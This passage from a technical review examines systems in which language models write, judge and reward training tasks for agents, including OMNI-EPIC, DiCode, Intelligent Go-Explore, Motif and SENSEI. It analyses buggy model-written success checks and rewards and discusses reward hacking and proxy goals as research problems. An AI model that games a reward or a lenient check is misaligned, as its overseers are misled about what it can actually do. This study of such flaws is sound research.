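The task generator then receives up to five similar tasks that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks rather than contrasting ones so that the generator would build on them. When they drew the examples uniformly from the archive instead, the robot learned only 5 tasks, compared with 16 in their main example run. When they left out the failed tasks, it learned 7, and the generator kept proposing tasks similar to ones the robot had already failed. They show only one run of each variant, so the exact numbers mean little, but both variants did worse, as expected.

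The generator is Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Its instructions are to propose a task that is both learnable and interesting, and to avoid mazes and anything that requires grabbing, carrying or stacking, because the robot can only push things. The model writes out its reasoning, then describes the objects and their movements, the condition for success and the rewards.

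"Learnable" has a looser meaning here than in OMNI, because OMNI-EPIC doesn't calculate learning progress. Instead, the language model uses the two lists of examples to estimate what the robot could learn next.

### From words to code

A second call to Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a program, guided by five example descriptions with their code. One function puts the robot and the objects in their starting positions. Another advances the simulation by a step and moves any objects that move by themselves, such as a platform. Separate functions calculate the reward, determine when the attempt ends, and check whether the robot completed the task.

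If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code. After five unsuccessful repairs, OMNI-EPIC discards the program and asks for a new task. This process doesn't catch code that runs but doesn't build what the task description specifies.

Next, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. A second judgment is useful because the generator sees only a small part of the archive and may repeat something it wasn't shown. Faldor and colleagues also argue that evaluating an idea is often easier for models than coming up with a good one. They compare the process to research, in which people get an idea from a few papers and then check the wider literature to see whether it is new.

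Both prompts spell out what "interesting" means:

| Criterion | Prompt for the task generator | Prompt for the second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | "Novel compared to the tasks the robot has already learned" | "Novel compared to the old tasks, to build a diverse skill set" |
| Surprise | "Creative or surprising" | "Creative or surprising" |
| Usefulness | "Useful according to humans, making it worth learning" | the same words |
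| Entertainment | "Optionally, the task can be fun and engaging to watch" | "Fun or engaging to watch" |
| Difficulty | a separate requirement that the task be learnable | "Not too easy for the robot to learn given its current skill set" |

In the second judgment, a task passes if it meets any one of the criteria, so a close repeat can qualify because it is entertaining or a little harder. This makes the filter much looser than the one in OMNI's Crafter experiment, where GPT-3 followed an example that marked a change of number as uninteresting. The prompts also don't tell the model to consider whether a task would prepare the robot for later ones, apart from a phrase about "progressing toward more complex challenges".

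OMNI's judge received only short descriptions. The new judge also receives the code, so it could detect a change in an object's starting position that the description leaves out, though its prompt doesn't include instructions to look for such changes.

In the run that Faldor and colleagues present in most detail, only one task failed the second judgment. This could mean the generator rarely repeats itself or the criteria are easy to meet. They also mention a possible failure in which the generator keeps proposing tasks that get rejected, because it isn't shown the archived tasks they resemble. They think this is unlikely, since each proposal starts from a different random task.

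### Training and revision

The robot is a simulated R2D2 that can drive forwards and backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing. It receives a small camera image and readings from its joints. For each task, a reinforcement learning algorithm called DreamerV3 trains a separate agent for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors.

A new agent copies the policy of the learned task whose embedding is closest to the new task's, and continues training from there. To test whether this helps, Faldor and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on the same generated tasks. Across five runs of 25 tasks, agents that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 42.1 to 69.5%), compared with 36.8% (31.6 to 53.7%) for those trained from scratch. The intervals overlap, but both groups faced the same tasks, and the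 gap widened as the runs went on.

This resembles Clune's condition that experience elsewhere should make a new environment easier to learn. However, the agents that started from an earlier policy had more training in total, having already spent at least two million steps on other tasks. Some of their advantage may come simply from knowing how to drive and jump. Starting agents from a randomly chosen policy in the archive would show how much depends on picking a similar task.

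If the agent fails, GPT-4o can revise the environment once, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. If the agent fails again, the task enters the archive as a failure. In one case, the robot could not get through terrain with obstacles, and OMNI-EPIC produced a course with the same objective but fewer obstacles.

### How one bridge led to another

A sequence of three bridge tasks shows how the steps work together. The first is one of the three starting tasks. It has two platforms 50 metres apart, connected by a bridge that is two metres wide and has two-metre gaps between its coloured segments.

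The first task OMNI-EPIC generated in this run keeps the coloured bridge but closes the gaps, reduces the distance to 20 metres and makes the segments move. There are five of them, numbered from 0 to 4, and the height of segment i in metres after t seconds is

zᵢ(t) = sin(π(t + 0.4i)).

Each segment rises and falls by a metre every two seconds, slightly out of step with its neighbours, so the robot has to time its crossing, which it learned to do.

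A later task combines the two ideas in a bridge with six moving segments and gaps between them, but its code makes each difficulty milder than in the earlier tasks. The gaps are one metre wide instead of two, and the delay between neighbouring segments is a third of a second instead of 0.4. The shorter delay reduces the greatest height difference between neighbours, which is 2 sin(πd/2) metres for a delay of d seconds, from 1.18 metres to 1.00.

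The language model created the task by combining two task descriptions. OMNI-EPIC had a policy for moving segments and another that could jump two-metre gaps, but an agent can inherit from only one earlier policy. The robot started from the policy for moving segments and had to learn the rest of the combined task in training.

### What the runs produced

Faldor and colleagues did five short runs with real training. In the one they show in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model that judges whether tasks are interesting rejected one more. The tasks included jumping over rolling logs, pressing a button to lower a drawbridge, knocking down a tower, and pushing a box against a wall to climb over the wall.

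Failures seem to have influenced later proposals. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, three later tasks included platforms but no pushing. The lists of failed tasks are meant to have this effect, though a few examples can't show how reliably they do.

The run also contained very similar tasks. In two consecutive tasks, the robot had to push a two-metre cube weighing 5 kilograms into a circular zone on a 50-metre square. The tasks differ in whether the square is called a platform or an arena, and in whether the robot's starting position is fixed or random. The second may be a revision of the first, but a count of separate tasks can include near-repeats like these.

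The other four runs produced very different tasks. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the starting tasks have little influence on the outcome. But all five runs started from the same three tasks, so the differences only show how much chance matters. Testing the influence of the starting tasks would require changing them.

To see what a longer run might look like, the researchers let OMNI-EPIC generate tasks for 200 iterations without training any agents and assumed that the robot learned every task. None of the three starting tasks had platforms or obstacles that moved by themselves, but the generated ones soon included moving platforms, levers and moving targets. The tasks ranged from dodgeball to search and rescue in a two-storey building.

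The long run skipped training, so its tasks were no longer tied to what the robot can do. One task involves clearing a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins. Another involves putting stacks of clean dishes on restaurant tables. Both descriptions require the robot to carry things, which it can't do and which the generator's prompt forbids. In a run with real training, failures would probably have steered the generator away from such tasks. The long run therefore shows how inventive the language model is, but not how much a robot could learn from the tasks.

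### Removing the archive or the judge

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions. One has no archive. The other doesn't ask the generator for interesting tasks or check afterwards whether the tasks are interesting. They call this second version "Learning Progress Only", although it only asks the model for learnable tasks and doesn't measure learning progress. The full system scored significantly higher than both on a measure of diversity and on a count of tasks created and learned.

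Removing the judge changes both the request for interesting tasks and the filtering of them, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Since the second judgment rejected so few tasks in the detailed run, the wording of the generator's prompt probably accounts for most of the effect, at least in short runs.

The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the request for interesting tasks but dropped the request for learnable ones. The robot learned none of the tasks in that run. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dropping that request, because the altered prompt also asked for rich environments with varied objects and terrain, which would be harder in any case. Still, the result suggests that a language model asked for interesting tasks, but not told to keep them learnable, will readily propose tasks that a simple robot can't learn.

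### Measuring variety by the text of the tasks

To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues embedded the description and code of every task, using the same kind of embedding that OMNI-EPIC uses to find similar tasks. They reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions of greatest variation and divided the result into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The score is the number of cells that contain at least one task.

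The researchers ran each version three times with simulated learning, and the full system filled the most cells. It also filled the most with coarser grids. The full system also did better in the runs with real training, but the differences weren't always statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to those runs being short.

The reported significance of the long runs deserves some caution too. Faldor and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the runs in two groups. With three runs in each group, the exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other. The reported value therefore probably relies on an approximation or a different way of counting the data.

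A larger problem is that the score uses distance in an embedding space, which reflects how different two texts are. A restaurant and a construction site are far apart even if the robot does much the same thing in both. Moving a ball to the other side of a goal might require the robot to behave differently, but it changes only one number in the code, so both versions may well fall into the same cell. A system prompted for novel and surprising tasks should produce more varied text than one that isn't. The score confirms this but can't show that the tasks teach a wider range of skills.

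There is a way to measure variety through the agents instead. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, tested every agent in every environment and clipped the scores, so that differences between hopeless attempts, or between near-perfect ones, didn't count. They then ranked the agents in each environment and scaled the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between environments E₁ and E₂ is

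d(E₁, E₂) = ‖r(E₁) − r(E₂)‖,

where r(E) is the list of ranks in environment E. Two obstacle courses are far apart if they put the agents in a very different order, even if they look similar. A course that merely changes the scenery leaves the order the same and adds nothing. This took about 82% more computation than a measure designed by hand for obstacle courses, but it doesn't depend on what the environments look like. OMNI-EPIC's archive already holds a collection of agents that could serve the same purpose.

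### Counting progress with a model's verdict

The other score, which also builds on POET, is Wang and colleagues' "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. It counts environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that the system eventually solves. No model or person has to judge whether an environment is interesting, because one that existing agents can already handle doesn't count as new.

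Faldor and colleagues added a third condition for their version, ANNECS-OMNI. A foundation model must also judge the task interesting compared with those already solved:

ANNECS-OMNI = Σ (suitable difficulty) × (solved) × (judged interesting),

where the sum is over all generated tasks and each factor is 1 or 0. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, with five runs of each.

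The condition added in ANNECS-OMNI makes it an unfair test of whether the interestingness judge is useful. OMNI-EPIC trains agents only on tasks that have already passed such a judge, so those tasks are likely to pass a similar one again. Its ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI scores were identical, so the extra condition removed none of its tasks. The condition could lower only the other systems' scores, including that of a system designed without the judge. If the judge systematically overrated a certain kind of task, ANNECS-OMNI would reward a system for producing it.

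The original ANNECS score is better evidence, and OMNI-EPIC also beat both reduced versions on it. This suggests that the archive and the judge help produce suitably difficult tasks that agents go on to solve, whether or not anyone finds them interesting. The result still depends on the model-written success check, which matched people's verdicts 72.7% of the time.

Faldor and colleagues describe the steady rise of ANNECS-OMNI as the best result so far for an open-ended algorithm, since it showed no sign of levelling off for as long as they could run the system. However, the runs were short, with only a couple of dozen training tasks, so OMNI-EPIC may not have reached the point where it would level off. Wang and colleagues ran POET for 60,000 iterations, and the original version kept pace with the improved one until it levelled off after about 20,000, because its obstacle courses could vary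 in only a few ways. The share of attempted tasks that OMNI-EPIC's agents learned was already falling during its runs. Faldor and colleagues interpret this as increasing difficulty, but it could also mean that the generator was beginning to outpace the agents' ability to learn.

The researchers also can't rule out that some environments resemble ones in the language models' training data, though they found no matches online. A copied environment can be as useful for training a robot as an original one. Copying matters more for the claim that the system could keep inventing new environments forever, which remains untested.

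### One agent for each task

OMNI-EPIC trains each agent on a single task. Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that these agents generalize across tasks, and say that their lab didn't have the resources to train one agent on a large set. An agent that trains on one ball-kicking task can inherit skills from an earlier policy, but if it picks up a proxy goal on that task, only variation within the task can correct it, not the other tasks in the archive.

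Two of the OMNI-EPIC researchers later helped train a single agent on many generated worlds. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, describe OMNI-EPIC's environments as learnable "in isolation" and set out to generate environments that build on each other. Their system, DiCode, trains an agent to play the game Craftax. A language model writes code for modified versions of the game, which can differ in landscape, the agent's equipment, enemy strength and goal. The agent spends a fifth of its training in the ordinary game and the rest in the modified versions.

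DiCode has no step for judging whether a world is interesting. To create a new world, it picks an existing one where the agent succeeds at least half the time but fails more than three quarters of the time in that world's existing variations. The language model then writes another variation, using a report of what the agent can and can't do. Among eligible worlds, DiCode favours those with a high p(1 − p), the success-rate measure that Sullivan and colleagues tried in Crafter.

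After two billion steps, DiCode's agents achieved an average return of 48.55 in 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, 17% more than the best alternative's 41.59. They made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15%, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which agents trained with the other methods never managed. These results show that environments written by a language model can improve one agent's performance in worlds it hasn't seen, which OMNI-EPIC didn't show. But the unseen worlds were all versions of the same game, with the same rules and rewards.

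Two variants of DiCode help explain the improvement. When the language model could choose new goals but not change the world, the average return fell to 42.82, barely above the best alternative. This suggests that most of the benefit came from changing the situations in which the agent practised, rather than from giving it new goals. When the model could reshape the world but received no information about the agent's performance, the return was 41.12, no better than training on the ordinary game, so the model's general idea of a good training world was not enough.

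Larger language models also produced better training worlds. With the rest of the system unchanged, the return rose from 44.38 with a 30-billion-parameter model to 45.88 with 80 billion and 48.55 with 235 billion. OMNI-EPIC used models from 2024, so current ones might well design better environments than those it reported.

Mitsides and colleagues say that distinguishing useful stepping stones from distracting environments is still an open problem. As with jungle wood in Minecraft, a world where success depends on luck can keep a high p(1 − p) even after the agent has nothing left to learn there. They suggest adding a measure of learning progress to correct this.

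## Rewards and success checks written by the model

After OMNI-EPIC accepts a task as interesting, what the robot learns depends on two functions that a language model wrote into the task's program. The reward drives training, and the success check determines whether the trained robot completed the task. A mistake in the reward can teach the robot the wrong behaviour or nothing. If the success check is wrong, the task archive can end up with a skill that the robot doesn't have.

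### Why there are two functions

Faldor and colleagues explain the division with the task "run forward". The success check only has to test whether the robot has passed a certain point. If the agent were rewarded only for passing that point, it would have to get there by chance, so the reward function rewards forward speed and rhythmic joint movements that resemble running. Faldor and colleagues prompt the model to write several such components, each easy to optimize. Each component also adds an opportunity for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designers wanted. They argue that the success check is less exposed to this because the agent never trains on it.

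That is true of a single agent's training, but the check also determines which policies later agents can inherit, which tasks are shown to the generator as learned, and which environments need revision. Tasks with lenient checks are more likely to count as learned than tasks with strict ones, so lenient checks can accumulate in the archive even if no agent deliberately exploits them.

The two functions are also less independent than the argument implies. The same model writes both in the same program, and they often share helper functions. In the construction-site task from the long run, the reward function records which pieces of debris the robot has delivered, and the success check reads that record.

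### Why the check is code

Faldor and colleagues tried using vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to judge whether a robot had solved its task. They gave the models one snapshot per second of the robot's attempt, along with the task description and the environment code. In preliminary tests the models weren't accurate enough, so the researchers checked success with code instead. They give no accuracy figures, and the result applies to models from 2024.

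Some of the difficulty may have come from the setup. A jump can begin and end between two snapshots. The prompt also included conflicting instructions for when the model was unsure, which were to make an educated guess and, in the next line, to answer that the robot had failed.

Code can read the exact position of every object in the simulator, so it works well for checking a goal like "the ball is between the posts". It is poorly suited to judging whether boxes have been arranged to look like an elephant, and it may not work at all for a real robot, because no program has access to the exact state of the real world. Faldor and colleagues expected vision-language models to take over this checking eventually.

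However, the switch to code lost a check on whether the environment matches the task description. The vision-language model's prompt included an instruction to consider this, and no step in the final system does so. GPT-4o receives both the description and the code when it judges a new task, but it is prompted only to decide whether the task is interesting.

### Comparing the check with people's verdicts

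To test the success checks, Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people through the online study platform CloudResearch. Participants watched videos of the robot attempting tasks, read the task descriptions, and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Their verdicts matched those of the success checks 72.7% of the time.

This is better than chance, but perhaps not by much. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, agents passed the check on 16 of the 22 tasks they trained on, which also happens to be 72.7%. If the videos had the same mix, a participant who answered "yes" every time would have agreed with the check just as often. Two judges who each said "yes" to 72.7% of the videos at random would agree on

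0.727² + 0.273² ≈ 60%

of them.

Some of the remaining 27.3% may come from people misreading a video or interpreting a description differently from one another, rather than from errors in the check. The percentage also combines two kinds of disagreement with different consequences. If the check passes a failed attempt, the archive wrongly records a skill as learned, and if it rejects a successful one, the generator receives a false example of something the robot can't do.

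### Two tasks with a cube

The published code for the two nearly identical tasks of pushing a cube into a circular zone shows how a false success can arise. The zone has a radius of three metres in both. Write p for the robot's position on the ground, c for the cube's and z for the centre of the zone. In Task 18, the robot succeeds if

‖c − z‖ < 3,

and in Task 19 it succeeds if

‖p − z‖ < 3.

The second formula doesn't include the cube. The variable in Task 19's code is called "cube_distance_to_target_zone", but the helper function that calculates it takes only one object and always measures that object's distance from the robot. A robot can therefore pass by driving into the zone without the cube. With random starting positions on a 50-metre square, the robot would begin inside the zone in about 1% of levels and pass without moving.

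The reward in Task 19 uses the same helper function. The component meant to reward pushing the cube instead rewards the robot for approaching the zone and gives it 5 points for each step it spends inside. A separate component rewards getting closer to the cube, so a robot waiting in the zone would score somewhat higher if the cube were beside it. The reward therefore gives the robot a weak, accidental incentive to bring the cube along, which the success check does not.

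The mistake probably comes from an example in the model's prompt. In that example, the robot crosses lava on a boat and has to enter a target zone itself, so measuring from the robot is correct. Task 19's code follows the example closely, including the 5-point bonus for being in the zone. For Task 18, the model wrote a different helper that measures the distance between any two objects.

Task 18 has problems of its own. Its description requires the cube to be entirely within the zone, but the check only tests the cube's centre, so nearly half of the cube can stick out. The reward is a bigger problem. The robot earns 1 point for every step on the platform and a bonus of 10 when the cube reaches the zone, at which point the episode ends. The training algorithm discounts each later step by a factor of 0.997, so survival in a very long episode is worth up to

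1 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333 points.

An agent that stops the cube just outside the zone and waits can earn more reward than one that finishes the task. Faldor and colleagues evidently knew of this problem, because in one of their ablations they prompted the model to end an episode only on failure if there is a reward for survival. In Task 19's description, the episode continues once the cube is in the zone. If Task 19 is a revision of Task 18, the revision fixed the problem of rewarding waiting but introduced a worse mistake in the success check.

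A pass on Task 19 would show only that the robot can drive to a marked spot. But OMNI-EPIC would still store it as a pushing skill, offer it to the generator to build on, and let later agents start from its policy. A person watching the video would see that the cube had not moved.

### Other mismatches in the published code

Several other programs have checks that are easier to pass than their descriptions suggest.

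| Task | What the description requires | What is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Get onto a wall | Push a box against the wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall | Touch any part of the wall |
| Destroy a tower | Knock over all ten blocks and leave none stacked | Bring all the blocks' centres to within one metre of the same height, which is also the distance between two stacked blocks |
| Topple a row of dominoes | Push a domino and start a chain reaction | Make any one domino move downwards faster than 0.1 metres per second, whether or not others follow |
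| Clean up a construction site | Pick up each piece of debris, put it in the right bin and return to the start | Touch each piece, make it touch the right bin and return to the start |

In the wall task, the wall is a box one metre wide on a ten-metre platform, so the robot can drive around it. The reward function gives 10 points each time the robot makes new contact with the wall, so the robot can collect points by bumping into it repeatedly. The construction-site task is impossible because the robot can't carry anything and the bins are solid boxes that can't hold anything, but a robot could still pass the success check by pushing debris against the bins.

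These examples stand out because they are wrong, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The check for the drawbridge task, for instance, matches the task's description well. Other checks are too strict. The code for the bridge with six moving segments uses half the end platform's thickness where it should use half its length, so the robot has to get within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre instead of just reaching the platform.

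Mistakes also affect the list of failed tasks. Faldor and colleagues attribute some failures to unsuitable rewards or incorrectly built environments. The generator receives these tasks, along with tasks that are too hard, as examples of what the robot can't learn. A bug in one pushing task could therefore steer the generator away from pushing in general.

### A wrong reward is a different problem from a proxy goal

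A robot trained on Task 19 might drive to the zone and ignore the cube, like the mouse that runs to the corner of the maze and ignores the cheese, but for a different reason. The mouse's reward is correct in every maze, and the mouse learns the wrong goal because the cheese is rarely away from the corner in training. In Task 19, the reward and the success check give credit for the wrong behaviour.

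Both cube tasks place the cube and the zone at random. An agent that merely drives to the zone fails almost every level under Task 18's check, because the cube starts inside the zone only about 1% of the time, but it passes every level under Task 19's check. More varied levels can't correct this behaviour if the code counts it as success. A level can distinguish it from the intended behaviour only if the reward is right.

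A correct check doesn't rule out proxy goals either. In Task 18, the cube is always the only red object in the scene, so "push the red object" and "push the cube" lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and the check passes both. Reading the code or watching a few attempts may be enough to find a wrong reward, but finding this kind of proxy requires a new situation, such as a blue cube next to a red ball.

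### How newer systems test their environments

Since OMNI-EPIC, researchers have begun generating large numbers of environments to train language models that act as agents. These environments are usually websites, command-line tasks or collections of software tools, not physical scenes. In their survey of this work, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider correctness the best-established part of evaluating such environments, ahead of diversity, complexity and realism.

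Even so, unchecked environments can be very unreliable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studied websites written by language models and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed by any executable sequence of actions within a set limit. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed broken steps that made tasks impossible, and applying the rules sometimes left people less able to complete the tasks. A language model asked to check each environment once also missed many of these defects.

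Agents learned poorly in the unchecked websites because errors in the environment caused many of their failures. Extra rewards for partial progress helped only a little, since the code that measured progress was unreliable in inconsistent environments. Agents did best with both verified environments and progress rewards. The 48.6% figure isn't comparable with the 72.7% agreement in OMNI-EPIC's study because it measures whether tasks are possible, not how often a check passes a failed attempt.

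The most basic test is whether the code runs. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that, like OMNI-EPIC, returns error messages to the language model for up to five attempts at repair. To save money, it tolerates errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage of generation. If four stages each had independent errors in 10% of cases, only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of environments would be free of errors. Task 19's code runs without crashing, so it would pass this kind of test.

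*AutoEnv* (2025) adds a test of the reward. Agents using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 attempt each environment, and the system discards it if the weaker model consistently scores higher. This is a clever way to find rewards that are close to random without knowing the right answer. But it would probably miss the error in Task 19, where a more capable agent would also be better at driving to the zone.

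A stricter approach is to generate a reference solution along with the task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) admits an environment to training only if its reference solution earns the full reward under the generated tests. This excludes tests that reject the reference solution and, as long as that solution is genuine, impossible tasks. It doesn't exclude tests that are too lenient. Task 19 would also pass this check, because a robot that correctly pushed the cube to the middle of the zone would itself end up within three metres of the centre.

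Reference solutions can also make tests too narrow. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) warns that tests written after the solution may fit that solution and reject other valid ones. Its system therefore drafts each test from the task description, then attacks the draft and refines it.

To catch a mistake like Task 19's, a system has to compare what the code does with what the description means. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which reports 5,018 generated environments, does this for software tools. When a tool's behaviour in a trial run departs from its specification, a model receives the code and a record of the run and repairs the tool. A success check could be tested in a similar way, by running it on attempts that should fail. For Task 19, putting the robot in the zone and the cube on the far side of the arena would expose the mistake, because the check would still report success.

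## Other ways of using a model's sense of interest

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model to judge whole tasks before an agent trains on them. Other systems use a model's judgment to suggest goals during play, choose where an agent starts exploring, reward the agent at every step, or select test questions for another model. The effect of a mistaken judgment depends on where the system uses it.

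### Proposing goals

Three systems from 2023 had language models suggest what an agent should do next. In ELLM, by Du and colleagues, the model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals that suit it. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes ELLM's reward as the cosine similarity between the goal and a caption of what the agent observes. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that ELLM helped agents cover more of the tasks in Crafter. LMA3, by Colas and colleagues, also uses a language model to decide whether an attempt achieved its goal. In Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, the model acts by writing code for a game-specific programming interface.

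Zhang and colleagues distinguish OMNI from ELLM because OMNI uses the agent's past successes. ELLM's model judges whether a goal suits the current situation, while OMNI's judges whether a task is new to this agent. In all of these systems, as in OMNI's kitchen experiment, there is no record of the goals that the model never suggests.

### Choosing where to explore from

Go-Explore, an algorithm that predates these uses of language models, keeps an archive of states an agent has reached in a game. It repeatedly picks a promising state, puts the agent back there and has it act at random from there. This helps because agents otherwise forget how to get back to promising places, or start exploring before they have returned. But it relies on hand-written rules. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it saves a state if the agent has reached a new location, or has reached a known one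 with more keys.

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces these rules with GPT-4. Intelligent Go-Explore, or IGE, first prompts GPT-4 to select the most promising state from the archive. GPT-4 then chooses a short series of actions from that state, given a list of the actions it has already tried there. It also judges whether each new state is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. In larger games, IGE archives every state first and then has GPT-4 remove the uninteresting ones, including earlier discoveries that no longer matter.

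GPT-4 is also the player, and no agent is trained. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, IGE solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations. It was 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, a standard method that follows one line of attempts to its end before trying another. Each puzzle has at most 1,152 possible sequences of operations, so an exhaustive search would also have succeeded eventually.

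Lu and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's choices one at a time. The table gives success rates in the Game of 24, in a BabyAI task that requires putting one object next to another, and in a text adventure called The Cooking Game.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IGE | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of archived state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
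| No filter on the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing actions at random lowered success the most, so IGE owes much of its success to GPT-4 playing well, not to its sense of what is interesting. Removing the filter lowered success by 20 percentage points in BabyAI and 28 in The Cooking Game, but with 25 runs per game, the confidence intervals overlap in both. The evidence that choosing states well matters is a little stronger, since choosing them at random lowered success by 36 points in BabyAI, where the intervals come close but do not overlap.

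The filter also kept the archive manageable. Without it, the archive in BabyAI grew about eight times larger. But this compares the filter only with saving everything, so a simple rule against near-duplicates might have worked as well. Lu and colleagues also tested a version of the original Go-Explore with a fixed rule based on visit counts, which succeeded 38%, 4% and 0% of the time. However, that version also chose its actions at random, which is enough to explain most of its failures.

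IGE's prompt defines an interestingly new state as a novel one that is "relevant to the task or could lead to further stepping stones". This criterion is about interest rather than difficulty, but it depends on a goal that someone has already set. It also applies to states instead of tasks. IGE constantly chooses the situation in which an agent attempts a task, which OMNI can't do. However, it chooses situations because they seem likely to lead to a solution, not because they would expose a bad habit.

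### Turning preferences into a reward

Klissarov and colleagues' method, Motif, uses a language model's judgments to train a reward function. The researchers applied it to NetHack, which displays short messages such as "The door opens." They collected games played by agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from them. For each pair, Meta's language model Llama 2 chose the better message or declined to choose.

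A small neural network then learned to give each message a number r that accounts for these choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a ≻ b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% for a difference of 1, and 88% for a difference of 2. Training adjusts the network to make Llama 2's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P over the preferred messages. When Llama 2 had no preference, training pulls the two rewards together. Only differences between rewards affect the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers rescale the rewards before using them.

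The agent receives a modified version of this number:

reward = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise.

N(m) is the number of times message m has appeared in the current game. The threshold ε is the median reward, so it removes the lower half of the rewards, where Llama 2's choices are mostly noise to the agent. The count makes a message worth an eighth as much the second time it appears and a twenty-seventh as much the third time. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, an agent that repeats a message forever gains only about 20% more than one that sees it once.

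Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. They also played more like people. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet 99% of the time, since doing so earns points. Motif's agents did so 33% of the time, although this figure varied widely between runs.

Motif prompts a language model to judge good play and progress, rather than interest, and the default prompt mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs. Still, some of the highest rewards went to messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which a person exploring the game would also value. The reward also had a bias towards longer messages that was unrelated to progress or interest.

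SENSEI, the system in Sancaktar and colleagues' paper, does ask about interest. It shows GPT-4 pairs of images from a game or a simulated robot's camera, asks which is more interesting and trains a reward on the answers with the same kind of preference model. It then adds a second reward for uncertainty:

reward = interest + β × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is how much eight networks disagree in their predictions of what will happen next. β is small in dull situations, so the agent heads for something interesting, and larger once it gets there, so it tries new things. During free exploration in two dungeon games based on NetHack, SENSEI's agents picked up keys, opened locked doors and completed the games more often than agents that sought only uncertainty. What they learned also helped them master the games faster afterwards.

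It is less certain how much of this comes from GPT-4's own sense of interest. For a simulated robot arm at a desk, the prompt lists what should count as interesting, such as holding an object, pushing a button or building a stack. Sancaktar and colleagues also tested a version without the list, in which GPT-4 first describes the scene and suggests what would be useful and interesting to explore. The robot touched the objects about as often as with the list, which suggests that the list wasn't necessary. However, they had also used hand-written rules about interesting states to select the image pairs for the desk experiment, to ensure enough contrast.

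GPT-4's answers were also noisy. Sancaktar and colleagues showed each pair from two camera angles, using a slightly different version of GPT-4 for each. The answers agreed for only 69.7% of pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. In one of the dungeon games, GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge images, possibly because the character's horned helmet could be mistaken for satanic imagery, so the researchers replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

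A trained reward is cheap to use and can score moments that nobody would describe as a task. At $0.002 per comparison, comparing 200,000 pairs costs about $400, and the agent can then train without further calls to GPT-4. But the model's judgment influences the agent much more directly than in OMNI, where a yes-or-no filter affects only which tasks the agent practises, and the agent still earns its reward by completing them. With a trained reward, the agent searches over millions of steps for whatever scores highest, including situations that score highly by mistake.

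Unlike OMNI's judge, a trained reward also doesn't account for what the agent can already do. In Motif, opening a door earns as much reward in the thousandth game as in the first. Motif and SENSEI therefore need a substitute for novelty, so Motif counts messages and SENSEI rewards uncertainty.

### Tests and training tasks for language models

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), who also developed IGE, use a judge of interest to find out what language models can do. One model acts as the "scientist" and another as the "subject", though the same model can play both parts. The scientist writes a family of related test questions as a program, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the new family with its nearest neighbours in an archive and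 discards it unless it is interestingly new.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 task families that passed the filter. The filter looks much stricter than OMNI-EPIC's, although some of the other attempts may have failed for different reasons, such as broken code. About 20% of proposals were still passing at the end. In the tests, GPT-4o could solve a logic riddle with 17 clues but sometimes failed at three arithmetic operations in a row.

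People considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed well with the automatic scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect, and both missed and false successes lower the score). The scoring counted slightly too many answers as successes, and agreement was lower on the hardest tasks. The survey had no question about whether the tasks were interesting, so it doesn't test the filter.

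Wrongly rejecting a challenge here can hide a weakness of the model, whereas in training it deprives an agent of practice. A tester may need to know that a model fails at a small variation of a problem it normally solves, but a filter for interesting novelty could discard that variation as a repeat. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could eventually train on such generated challenges too.

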